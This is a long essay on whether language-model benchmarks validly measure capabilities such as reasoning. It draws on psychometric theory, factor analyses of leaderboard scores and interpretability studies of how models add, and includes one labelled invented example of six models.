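*Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) argues that attempts to change one psychological variable are likely to be both fat-handed, meaning that they also change other causes of the outcome, and soft, meaning that the variable's usual causes continue to act on it. The argument doesn't apply to every experiment in psychology. A researcher can give people a drug or a textbook and observe the effect on their scores with no more difficulty than in other sciences, but it is harder to show that a particular state of mind changed the scores.

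Research on ego depletion is a good example. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just resisted cookies should give up sooner on a hard puzzle. But Eronen and Bringmann (2021) point out in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* that resisting cookies may also make people angry or less motivated, and either could affect how they do on the puzzle. When many laboratories tested for ego depletion together in 2016, the average effect was close to zero (0.04 standard deviations). Three years later, Wimmer and colleagues examined a common task meant to use up self-control, crossing out letters according to complicated rules, and found no evidence that it affected self-control.

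To discover what an intervention changed, researchers need separate measures of self-control, motivation and anger that they can trust. This is a problem for anyone who wants to validate a test by intervening on the attribute it is meant to measure, because the only evidence that the attribute changed may be a score on a similar test. Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature, but they could start without a reliable thermometer because everyone agreed that a pot over a fire was getting hotter. Psychologists have few manipulations whose effects are so uncontroversial. Eronen and Bringmann still think progress is possible. They recommend clearer definitions and repeated rounds of validation, which would make it easier to target an intervention and measure its effects.

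Sometimes there may be no single thing to intervene on. Patients who report poor concentration may mean that their mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off the subject. Eronen argues that these are distinct phenomena with different causes and effects, so a treatment for "poor concentration" could change one without changing the others. Intelligence may be similar. Van der Maas and colleagues propose that scores on mental tests correlate because many separate abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up. If so, researchers could intervene only on those abilities, because there would be no general intelligence (g) to raise or lower.

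### What researchers can do with a network

A neural network removes several of the obstacles that come with human subjects, at least for researchers who have access to its weights:

- **Exact copies.** Researchers can alter one copy of a model and keep another as it was, so any difference between the two comes from the alteration or from chance in how the model picks its words. Cipolotti and colleagues had to compare their patients with other people of similar age and education.
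- **Reversible changes.** An ablated attention head works again as soon as researchers stop interfering with it. They can also weaken a head by a tenth or a half to see whether the scores follow. A stroke is usually permanent, and nobody can take back a year of school.
- **Repeated trials without memory.** To explain what a probability of .90 means for one person, psychometricians imagine asking Mr Brown the same question again and again and brainwashing him in between. A language model with no stored notes from earlier conversations needs no brainwashing, and can meet the same question a thousand times as if for the first time.
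- **Full recording.** Researchers can save every activation that a model computes on the way to an answer. A brain scan gives only a coarse and indirect picture of what billions of neurons are doing.

With these advantages, researchers can find out exactly which numbers an intervention changed. They still need a reason to think those numbers are involved in reasoning, rather than in grammar or the format of the question. Switching off an attention head might disturb all three, which would make the intervention fat-handed, like the plate of cookies.

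## Is the causal claim about one model or about differences between models?

When researchers switch off an attention head and a model's benchmark score falls, they learn something about that model. But people who say that a benchmark measures reasoning usually mean that models which reason better get higher scores, which is a claim about differences between models. The causal definition of validity mentions only "variations" in an attribute, which could be changes within one test-taker or differences between test-takers. In their 2003 paper on latent variables, Borsboom and colleagues argued that the usual statistical models in psychology support causal claims only about differences between people. If they are right, an ablation experiment on one model and a factor analysis of a thousand models could both be sound and still have little bearing on each other.

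### What a factor reveals about one person

The argument concerns the most common kind of study, in which many people take the same test once. Suppose a latent variable model gives people at John's level of intelligence a .70 probability of answering a question correctly. This could mean that John would get it right 70% of the time if he could answer it repeatedly, each time as if it were new. It could also mean that 70% of the people at his level would always get it right and the other 30% never would. Because each person answers only once, the data would look the same in both cases.

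In psychometrics, local homogeneity is the assumption that the measurement model fitted to a population also holds within each individual. Ellis and Van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that this assumption does not follow from the other assumptions of a latent variable model. Researchers cannot test it by asking people the same question repeatedly, because people remember the question.

Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in intelligence between people can cause differences in their scores. The two are correlated, the difference in intelligence comes first, and people who do not differ in intelligence do not differ in expected scores. They reject the further claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. They argue that a cause has to vary with its effect, and that the model treats each person's intelligence as a constant.

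Borsboom and colleagues think the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent is really a comparison between people. We can be confident that he would have failed the test with the intelligence of a fruit fly, but only because we know how fruit flies behave, which tells us nothing about how Einstein's mind worked. With height, if Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as someone who is naturally that tall, so moving one person along the scale has the same effect as replacing him with another person. Nobody has shown that this is true of intelligence.

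They also imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, perhaps remembers Fibonacci, and writes 13. This story involves perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence does nothing at any step. Two equally intelligent people might also fail the same puzzle for different reasons, one because he forgets the patterns and the other because he can't picture a shape rotating. Temperature, by contrast, changes every thermometer reading by the same process.

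The structure within individuals can differ greatly from the structure across them. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Molenaar and others in which one simulated person's scores followed a one-factor model, another's a two-factor model, and so on. At any given moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted the population very well, even when most individuals had some other structure.

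The weakest part of the argument is the premise that a constant can't be a cause. The thickness of a bridge's girders is constant, but an engineer can still say that the bridge stands because they are thick, since it would fall if they were thinner. On an account like Eronen's, which defines causes by what would happen under an intervention, that makes the thickness a cause. A language model's weights are also constant from one question to the next, and researchers can change them and see what happens. But the rest of the argument holds, since a statistical model of how people differ doesn't show what would happen if one of them changed.

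### Three kinds of construct

Borsboom and colleagues classify constructs by how differences between people relate to changes within a person. A construct is locally homogeneous if people differ from one another along the same dimension on which each person changes over time. Arousal might be an example, since a calm person who becomes agitated may end up in the same state as someone who was agitated all along.

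A locally heterogeneous construct has a clear structure across people, but its structure within a person varies from one person to another. Attitudes may be an example. For some people, good and bad feelings about a politician may be opposite ends of a single scale, while for others they may be fairly independent. Researchers who fit one model to everybody would miss this difference.

A construct is locally irrelevant if it varies between people but hardly varies within any one person. A very stable personality trait would be an example. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that such a trait belongs to the population, and that processes in individuals give rise to it but don't contain it. They don't mean that the trait is unimportant or unreal. They also found it embarrassing that psychologists couldn't say which of the three groups intelligence belonged to.

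### Factors in the scores of language models

AI researchers have now looked for factors behind language models' test scores, as psychologists did with people's. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They found that three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and labelled them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The labels fit only roughly. The reasoning factor was closely related to scores on mathematics problems, but also to scores on spotting toxic comments, and it was only weakly related to scores on two tasks meant to test deductive reasoning.

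Burnell and colleagues warn that the sample was small, that the interpretation of factors is partly subjective, and that the factor model fitted rather poorly. Its comparative fit index was .70, where 1 is the best possible value and researchers usually want at least .90. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless suggest that language models "might share a common underlying cognitive structure". Inferring what is inside each model from differences between models requires something like local homogeneity. Molenaar's simulated people also produced a tidy set of factors, even though they didn't share a structure.

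In a later, larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used 591 models and 12 tests chosen to represent four abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. The four abilities did not separate as planned. The data supported a general factor, on which all the tests loaded, and a narrower one that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac call it "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or mere achievement, roughly what a model has picked up in training.

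In 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced seven benchmark scores for 77 models to three principal components, which captured 96.7% of the variance. They wanted to predict how larger models would do on harder tasks, which doesn't require the components to correspond to any attribute.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis by Ryan Kearns, offers model size as an alternative explanation for these general factors. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. A standard five-factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the five factors explained. The number of parameters in a model (roughly, its weights) accounted for 47% of the variation in that dominant factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was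 largely a stand-in for size.

Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects the capabilities, the capabilities affect the scores, and scores can rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Three substantial factors replaced the dominant general factor, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. However, nearly the same three appeared when Kearns used the S-shaped curve and left size out. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the general factor, and the result is weaker evidence about size than it first appears.

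A factor could correlate with model size and still be real. Older children know more words than younger ones, but vocabulary and age are different things. If size makes models better at reasoning, a factor that represented reasoning would correlate with size. To distinguish reasoning from size, researchers would need models of the same size that differed in reasoning, or some way to change reasoning without changing size.

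Kearns says that none of this supports a causal conclusion, because the data are observational, and recommends intervening on the circuits inside models as a next step. Kearns also questions whether language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the models on offer change quickly. The leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025, when its organisers judged that its benchmarks no longer tested what newer models could do.

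*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a causal analysis. Jin and colleagues used the same leaderboard but grouped the models by base model, the original model from which developers had fine-tuned the others. For five of the eight most common base models, the fine-tuned versions varied in much the same way across six benchmarks. For the other three, the pattern was clearly different. Jin and colleagues also hid some of the scores of models based on Qwen2.5-14B, and reconstructed them better with data from that family alone than with data from the whole leaderboard. Both results suggest that a factor analysis of all the models together mixes populations with different structures.

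For four of the base models, Jin and colleagues fitted a chain of causes in which general ability affects instruction following, and instruction following affects mathematical reasoning. In the family based on Llama-3-8B, for example, the link between general ability (z₁) and instruction following (z₂) was

z₂ = 2.76z₁ + 24ε₂

where ε₂ stands for influences on instruction following that don't come through general ability. In the family based on Llama-3.1-8B, the weight on z₁ was only 1.52. So even families that fit the same causal diagram differ in how strongly one capability is supposed to affect another.

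Jin and colleagues interpret each arrow in their diagram as an effect that would spread through a model's internal mechanisms if someone intervened on the capability where the arrow starts. But most of their evidence comes from comparing different fine-tuned models. They limit their causal conclusions to the four base models and acknowledge that it is unclear what an intervention on one of the factors would be in practice. The diagram also depends somewhat on which base models are included. When they added two more, the first factor no longer represented general ability and instead reflected a trade-off between general reasoning and following instructions.

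They did try one real intervention, fine-tuning several base models on about 500 examples of instruction following. All four models in their comparison became much better at following instructions. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 23% to 28% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% in Qwen2.5-14B. But it stayed at 5% in Llama-3-8B, one of the models for which the diagram predicts a gain, and fell from 13% to 12% in Gemma-2-9B. A low starting point may have hidden a small effect in Llama. Still, someone who tested only the two Qwen models would have been wrong about what the same training does to the others.

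### Six models with one factor

An invented example shows how much a factor can differ from what happens inside the models it describes. Suppose six models take tests of addition, multiplication and division. Models A, C and E have memorised many problems and look up the answers. Models B, D and F work each problem out. A has memorised more problems than C, and C more than E, while B makes fewer mistakes than D, and D fewer than F. For simplicity, there is no random error, and a model that can't find an answer scores nothing.

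| Model | Method | Addition | Multiplication | Division | All three scores after ablating lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lookup | 90 | 80 | 70 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | Calculation | 80 | 70 | 60 | 80, 70, 60 |
| C | Lookup | 70 | 60 | 50 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D | Calculation | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60, 50, 40 |
| E | Lookup | 50 | 40 | 30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| F | Calculation | 40 | 30 | 20 | 40, 30, 20 |

All three scores fall by ten points from each model to the next. One factor accounts for every difference in the table, and a researcher would probably call it arithmetical ability. Nothing in the original scores shows that the models use two methods.

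Suppose researchers find the components responsible for lookup and ablate them in each model. A, C and E lose all their points, and B, D and F lose none. Researchers who had experimented only on A would conclude that the tests measure memorised answers, while those who had experimented only on B would conclude that memorised answers don't affect the scores. The average addition score falls by 35 points, from 65 to 30, but no single model loses 35 points. The three tests still correlate at .98 or higher across the six models, because a model that has lost its method does badly on all of them. A new factor analysis would therefore give little sign of the ablation.

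The size of a memorised table causes the difference in scores between A and C, and the reliability of a procedure causes the difference between B and D. It is hard to name a single attribute whose variation causes the difference between A and B. One could still say that the test measures arithmetical ability and that this ability takes two forms. Borsboom and colleagues allow for this when they say that different processes can give rise to one latent variable. A sceptic would object that A and B share only their tendency to get sums right, which the scores already record.

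The factor would still predict how well the models do on more problems of the same kind, but perhaps not on problems with much larger numbers, which A is unlikely to have memorised.

### Asking one model the same question many times

Language models can answer the same question repeatedly without remembering earlier trials, so researchers can resolve the kind of ambiguity found in John's .70. They can take a hundred models with the same overall score, ask each one the same question a thousand times, and see whether every model is right about 70% of the time or whether seventy are always right and thirty are always wrong.

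The answer will depend partly on how researchers run the models. The software can choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, or always take the most probable one. With random choice, a model may answer the same question correctly 700 times in a thousand. With the other setting, it will give practically the same answer every time, so its probability of being right will be close to either 0 or 1. Researchers therefore have to specify the setting before they can state a model's probability of answering correctly.

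Repeated trials also have a more serious limit. If a single latent variable η is behind the scores on tests j and k, and the errors are independent, the covariance between the two scores is

Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) = λⱼλₖVar(η)

Across a leaderboard, η varies, so the scores covary. Within one unaltered model, η is constant, like the length of Borsboom's identical rods, so the covariance is zero. If a model takes a logic test and a mathematics test a thousand times in fresh conversations, an unusually high logic score should not predict its next mathematics score. In the terms of the 2003 paper, the ability of a finished model is locally irrelevant. We can learn from repeated testing how much its scores fluctuate by chance, but not how its abilities are organised.

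Interventions can supply the missing variation within one model. If researchers weakened a component step by step and the scores on both tests fell together, the component would matter for both. This wouldn't show that the component is for reasoning, but it would provide information about one model that no leaderboard can.

### Is an altered model the same individual?

A patient who has a stroke is still the same person, but it is less obvious whether a copy of Llama with one attention head missing is Llama in a different state or a new, very similar model.

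Researchers already differ in how they treat altered copies of a model. Burnell and colleagues suggest that ablated versions of existing models could provide more data for factor analysis, which would make each altered copy a new member of the population. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most of them because they were too similar to others. They note that there is no accepted criterion for what makes a model distinct, and propose a scale from models with an entirely new architecture down to clones and models with adjusted parameters. An ablated copy would be near the bottom of that scale, so Ilić and Gignac would probably remove the copies that Burnell and colleagues would add.

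Counting altered copies of a model as independent members of a sample can distort a factor analysis. If someone added 500 ablated copies of one model to a sample of 29, the factors would mostly describe how that model breaks down, and the sample would seem much larger than it was. A researcher can avoid this by recording which model each copy came from and analysing differences between copies of the same model separately from differences between models.

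A causal claim about one model depends on whether the alteration moves the model along the dimension on which models ordinarily differ, as platform shoes change a person's height. It doesn't matter much whether we call the original and the altered copy one individual or two. Researchers could test whether an alteration moves a model along that dimension by ablating part of a strong model until its total score matches that of an ordinary weaker model, then comparing the two models' answers question by question.

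In the invented example, someone could delete a random selection of A's memorised answers until it got as many additions right as D. A would then fail on the problems whose answers it had lost, however easy they were, while D would tend to fail on long problems with many steps, so the altered A would not be interchangeable with D. If the two did make the same kinds of mistake, that would be some evidence that the ability was locally homogeneous.

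### How to connect the two levels

The most direct way to connect experiments on single models with differences between models is to repeat the same intervention on many models. If researchers ablated lookup in all six invented models, they would find the two groups that the factor analysis missed. With real models, it is harder to say what counts as the same intervention. The fifth attention head in the tenth layer of Llama has no counterpart in Qwen, so researchers can't remove the same head from both. They can instead use the same procedure to search each model for components that respond to a certain kind of problem, or fine-tune each model on the same examples, as Jin and colleagues did.

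The choice of models matters as much as their number. Ten versions of Llama probably share most of their internal mechanisms, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among ten models that different companies trained from scratch. One comparison of ablation profiles is a start, but it covers only three models, while the leaderboard factors describe thousands.

Researchers can also check, as Ritchie and colleagues did for schooling, whether the changes in scores follow the loadings. The loadings are estimated from differences between models, but they should still match the changes within one model if the intervention changes only the latent variable and the model fitted to the population also holds within the individual. In the invented example, the three tests have equal loadings, so lowering the factor should reduce all three scores by the same amount. Deleting half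 of A's memorised answers at random would instead reduce them by 45, 40 and 35 points. These unequal drops would show that the deletion had not simply moved A down the scale on which the six models differ.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training, are another source of evidence. They are the closest equivalent to the repeated measurements of one person that Borsboom and colleagues recommended. Researchers could fit a factor model to the test scores of a single model's checkpoints and see whether its factors and loadings resemble those found across the models on a leaderboard. But almost every score improves during training, so a general factor might appear only because later checkpoints are better at everything, just as a general factor on a leaderboard may reflect model size. It would be more informative to check whether scores on different reasoning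 tests jump at the same points in training, beyond the general improvement, and whether scores on the same tests jump together in other models.

If the results agreed on all of these checks, researchers would have some reason to treat a leaderboard factor as a guide to what happens inside a particular model. If they agreed within model families but not between them, a benchmark might still be valid for comparing two versions of Llama, but comparing Llama with Qwen could be like comparing A with B.

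## Can a capability exist inside a model and cause its scores?

On the causal account, we can use a benchmark to compare how well Llama and Qwen reason only if reasoning is something both models have. AI researchers seldom say whether they believe this, and they use the word "capability" in at least two ways. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a model's stable pattern of performance on groups of similar test items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats capabilities as latent variables that predict and explain behaviour. A model that keeps solving logic puzzles has the capability by definition in the first sense, but in the second sense the capability is something further that explains its success. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability presupposes some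 theory of what it is to have one.

### Freiesleben's case against the causal account

In March 2026, Freiesleben argued that the causal account requires more than anyone can currently defend for language models. Human reasoning is at least plausibly connected to biological and cognitive mechanisms, whereas a model might only behave as if it reasoned. Inferring an inner attribute from behaviour takes strong evidence, and Freiesleben says that those who claim the attribute exists must provide it.

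Realists could appeal to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts of a network produce its behaviour. But its successes mostly concern narrow matters, such as facts about Paris, mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. Freiesleben accepts these as partial support for realism, but wants robust links between internal structures and the whole range of behaviour that people associate with reasoning.

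A strict realist could instead conclude that models have no such attributes and that researchers should stop talking about models' capabilities. Freiesleben thinks this goes too far, because the vocabulary helps people describe and predict what models do, whether or not it refers to anything inside them.

The remaining option is to say that a capability is just the corresponding behaviour. This makes it easy to show that capabilities exist, but it gives up the claim that they cause test scores. A model that does well on reasoning tasks may also do well on theory of mind tasks, which test whether it can work out what other people believe, but the one behaviour doesn't cause the other. This leaves only statistical associations, which the nomological account already includes.

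Freiesleben therefore recommends starting with a network of constructs, and suggests borrowing the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In this theory, reasoning is a broad ability, like working memory, and covers narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task and take a weighted average as the reasoning score. They would then check whether, across many models, this score correlates with working memory, as the theory predicts, and not with emotional intelligence. Some studies suggest that language models can reason very well with very poor working memory. Such a mismatch could mean that the benchmarks are bad, which Freiesleben would usually suspect first, or that the human theory doesn't fit models.

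Borsboom had objected that no network in psychology is detailed enough to single out one attribute. Freiesleben replies that this may be a practical limit, since psychologists can't give the same people hundreds of tests, while AI researchers can easily give a model that many. Freiesleben also responds to the complaint that correlations are never enough, arguing that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so the scores must at least fit the network. If there is no such structure, a good fit still partly justifies using words like "reasoning" about models.

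### What a realist can reply

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Freiesleben, but a defender of the causal account could make several. One is that fragmentary evidence doesn't show that an attribute is absent. Researchers began with narrow behaviours because these are easier to study, and their failure to find a mechanism of reasoning is weak evidence against one unless their methods would have detected it. The evidence for people isn't obviously better. Studies of brain damage have produced conflicting results about which regions fluid intelligence depends on, but few people conclude that humans lack it. This reply only leaves open the possibility that a model can reason, so someone who claims that a particular benchmark is valid for reasoning still has to give positive evidence.

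A realist can also say that reasoning may have more than one mechanism. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, and each has real parts that make it do so. Perhaps Llama and Qwen reason in equally different ways. The sceptic's objection about the six invented models would still apply, because Llama and Qwen may share only a tendency to get the right answers.

The objection that behaviours do not cause one another is correct, but it works only against someone who already equates the capability with behaviour. In a reflective model, an underlying attribute causes both the reasoning score and the theory of mind score, so neither has to cause the other. In language models, one behaviour can affect a later one, because the steps a model writes out become part of the input for its final answer. This is only a partial exception, since it happens within a single response and not between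 two benchmarks.

The claim that causal structures always show up as correlations needs a further assumption. An attribute that hardly varies among models produces almost no correlation, as with Borsboom's identical rods, and two effects in opposite directions can cancel out. A benchmark could therefore be a valid test of reasoning and still fail to fit the network.

A good fit also doesn't show which attribute the benchmark measures. If reasoning and working memory correlate across models, model size could again be the cause. The prediction that reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated is more informative, because size would probably improve both. But for the same reason, this prediction would probably fail for many sets of models, whatever is going on inside them.

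### Does "can reason" explain anything?

Treating capabilities as causes raises an older problem, which even much better interpretability results would not solve. "Fragile" describes a disposition. A fragile glass is one that would break if struck. Saying that the glass broke because it was fragile sounds like saying that it broke because it was the kind of thing that breaks. Similarly, if "can reason" means "would succeed at reasoning tasks if it tried", a model's ability to reason seems a poor explanation of its success.

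Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, defend a definition of this kind, on which a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up the same definition.

They use the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, to explain what it has to achieve. A single correct judgement might be luck, so Kevin has to be reliable. He may also have the ability and fail to show it, for instance in a badly lit room. And he could be right every time without having the ability, because he might have memorised these particular vases or be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Language models raise all three problems, since their scores vary with the wording of the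 prompt and they may have seen the answers in training.

In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This doesn't mean that the model has a will. Their behavioural test is whether the output changes when someone makes a relevant change to the question and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model following an instruction to answer 57 to every question would fail the first part of the test. A model that always gave a total one too high would pass, because it would be trying to add and getting it wrong.

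The definition separates two things that a benchmark score mixes together. In simplified form, the score is

s = ap + (1 − a)g

where a is the share of questions that the model tries to answer in the intended way, p is its success rate on those questions, and g is how often it is right by accident on the rest. Let p be .9 and g be .2. With a prompt that gets the model to try on half the questions, it scores 55%. With a better prompt, it tries on 90% of them and scores 83%, although p is the same. Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding the answers that were not attempts, and testing each model under the conditions that suit it best. They add that the result becomes less trustworthy when few attempts are left.

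If p is only the success rate on these questions, it contributes to the score by arithmetic, just as a football team's second-half goals are part of its final total rather than a cause of it. The causal account needs something that explains why the model succeeds on the questions it attempts.

The usual reply is that a disposition has a physical basis, and that this basis causes the behavior. A glass breaks because of how its atoms bond and the tiny cracks in its surface. A language model's basis would be its weights and the computations they lead to. Harding and Sharadin similarly describe Kevin's competence as grounded in features of his cognition that stay the same when the lights go out. Their definition doesn't depend on this, though. They think we can judge whether an output is directed at adding before we settle whether such explanations are ultimately causal.

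The reply leaves open whether the attribute is the disposition or its basis. If it is the basis, it clearly causes the answers, but it may differ from one model to the next, just as a glass and a biscuit are fragile for different reasons. If it is the disposition, many models can share it, but its basis alone seems to cause the answers.

A defender of the causal account could take the attribute to be the property of having some basis, whatever it is, that leads to success. This property can be a cause on an account like Eronen's, which defines causes by interventions. Its causal role is trivial only when the test consists of the same performances that define the ability. Suppose "can add" means that a model would give correct answers to sums written in digits, but the benchmark consists of stories about people buying apples. It is then an open question whether differences in the ability to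 add cause differences in the scores, since most of the differences in scores might come from how well the models read.

The explanation that a model got a sum right because it can add has some content, even though it sounds trivial. It rules out the explanations that the model guessed, had seen the answer before, or was following an instruction to say 57.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a harder case for their definition, in which developers have trained a model so successfully that no prompt could ever get it to try to write hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it had lost the ability. As a possible repair, Harding and Sharadin suggest that a model can do something only if some action available to it would lead to that result, and that an action's availability depends on how likely the model is to produce it. Someone who identifies the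 capability with its basis would instead ask whether the weights still contain whatever used to produce the hate speech.

Harding and Sharadin also accept that their behavioural test can't distinguish two capabilities that lead to the same outputs in all conditions, and that any set of outputs will be compatible with more than one explanation. To find the best explanation, researchers may have to look inside the model and intervene there.

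### What could "the ability to add" refer to?

Freiesleben thinks researchers have found mechanisms for some narrow operations, including addition. Addition is simple enough to illustrate what an attribute might be. The ability to add could be a component of a particular model, an algorithm that different components could carry out, or a pattern of behaviour.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They found that the models' activations for a number a have roughly the form

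helix(a) = C[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …]ᵀ

with four periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C turns the nine numbers in the brackets into a vector of the size the model uses. Each cosine and sine together give a position on a dial. On the dial with a period of 10, the numbers 23, 33 and 43 all point the same way, so this dial records the last digit. The plain a in the brackets adds a straight line, which helps to distinguish small numbers from large ones. A line and a circle together make a helix.

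A model could then add by turning the dials, because the angle for a + b is the sum of the angles for a and b:

2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a + b)/T

For 23 + 34, the dial for last digits starts at 3 and moves forward 4 to reach 7. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers.

They used activation patching to check whether the models rely on the helix. They gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation for that number with the one for a, and measured how much the model's internal score for the answer a + b rose. At the best layer, substituting the whole activation raised the score by 8.34 points. Substituting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general statistical summary of the activation and 3.09 for a polynomial. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing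 the entire activation. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, for which the general summary worked better.

If the ability to add is a component or set of components, GPT-J has some good candidates. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. Patching 20 of the model's 448 heads produced 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To show that these components are the ability to add, researchers would have to ablate them and find that addition suffers while other abilities mostly survive. This would be hard to show because the same MLP layers also process every other text that GPT-J receives. Even a clear result would identify components that only GPT-J has, so differences in those components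 couldn't explain why Llama scores higher.

Models with quite different components can use the same algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix for the sum in all three models, although they traced the individual steps only in GPT-J. The best evidence that a model uses an algorithm is that changing one of the intermediate values changes the output as the algorithm implies. For example, if someone replaces the helix for 23 with the helix for 25 while the model is computing "23 + 34", the model should answer 59. The patching experiments come close to this test, but they measured how much the score for the expected answer rose, not how often the model gave that answer.

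*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a rival description of these models, attributing their arithmetic to a bag of heuristics that individual neurons carry out. Some neurons, for instance, promote answers in a certain range, and others promote answers with a certain pattern of digits. The two descriptions may be partly compatible, since many neurons with simple effects could together approximate a rotation. If they aren't, researchers will disagree about what attribute an addition test measures even when they agree on every score.

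The causal account also requires that differences in the attribute cause differences in scores. If all three models use the Clock algorithm, its presence can't explain why Llama scores 98% and Pythia 77%. The attribute would have to come in degrees, such as how accurately a model turns the dials or reads off the result. The patching experiments used only sums that the model could already solve, so they give little evidence about why it fails on others. Researchers could test the idea by gradually blurring Llama's helix and checking whether Llama starts to miss the same sums as Pythia.

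A capability is easiest to establish if it is a pattern of behaviour. Researchers can test sums in digits and in words, with larger numbers and unusual phrasing, and apply Harding and Sharadin's test for whether the model is trying, all without examining its internals. People and calculators can share the same pattern. But the pattern includes the model's answers on the test, so it can't cause them.

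For addition, then, an algorithm that models carry out more or less accurately seems the best choice for the causal account. The equivalent for reasoning is harder to identify, because there is no agreed description of the procedure and there may be many procedures.

### Which account should AI evaluators use?

Much recent work on AI evaluation avoids the problem by adopting some version of the inferential account. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the evidence supports a particular claim, not whether a benchmark is valid in itself, and notes that Borsboom and colleagues see validity differently. It distinguishes claims about a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they can't.

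Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The conclusion that it will also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook is a claim about a criterion. An evaluator can check it by testing whether Olympiad scores predict textbook scores, without knowing whether both depend on mathematical reasoning. The conclusion that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much stronger claim. For that, Salaudeen and colleagues would want evidence that the scores agree with other measures of reasoning, that they differ from measures of other things, such as memorisation, and that the construct has a place in a nomological network. They say that an explicit network for AI constructs is missing. Even the simpler comparisons are uncommon, as only 35.2% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others for similar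 phenomena.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the same general approach a logical form:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measurements of a set of models, together with a set of assumptions, imply an inference. As in Kane's approach, researchers look for evidence about each assumption, then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For example, other researchers used the original method to collect new images for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about how models rank at classifying images more readily than claims about how many errors they will make.

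This procedure works well when the inference is about performance. When it is about a latent capability, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a theory that explains what the construct is and how it relates to other constructs. They concede that it is still unclear how "cognition" in language models works, and the inferential account doesn't supply such a theory.

This is one reason to treat the accounts as complementary. Hood (2009) suggested doing so in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, before Freiesleben and Zezulka did. Freiesleben mentions a way to combine all three accounts, in which nomological networks supply the theory, inferential arguments cover practical uses, and causal accounts add a causal interpretation where one is possible.

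Researchers may also be able to use the same statistics without agreeing about what exists. Peterson's *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences* describes a dispute over whether choosing a reflective model commits a researcher to the existence of the construct. Borsboom and colleagues held that it does, and Hood later argued that it doesn't necessarily. An AI researcher could perhaps fit a reflective model to leaderboard scores because it predicts well, and leave open whether its factors correspond to anything in the AI models.

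The accounts still give different answers in some cases. Scores on a reasoning benchmark could have all the correlations that the network predicts even if each model relied on hundreds of unrelated heuristics. The benchmark could still measure reasoning on the nomological account, but not on the causal account, because no single attribute would be producing the differences in scores. A company that wants a model to fill in tax forms can ignore this disagreement as long as the scores predict which models make fewer mistakes. But the disagreement matters to a developer who plans to alter a model, because correlations across a leaderboard don't show whether damage to one part of the model would lower all its reasoning scores or only its score on syllogisms.

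## What must an intervention on a model do to count as evidence?

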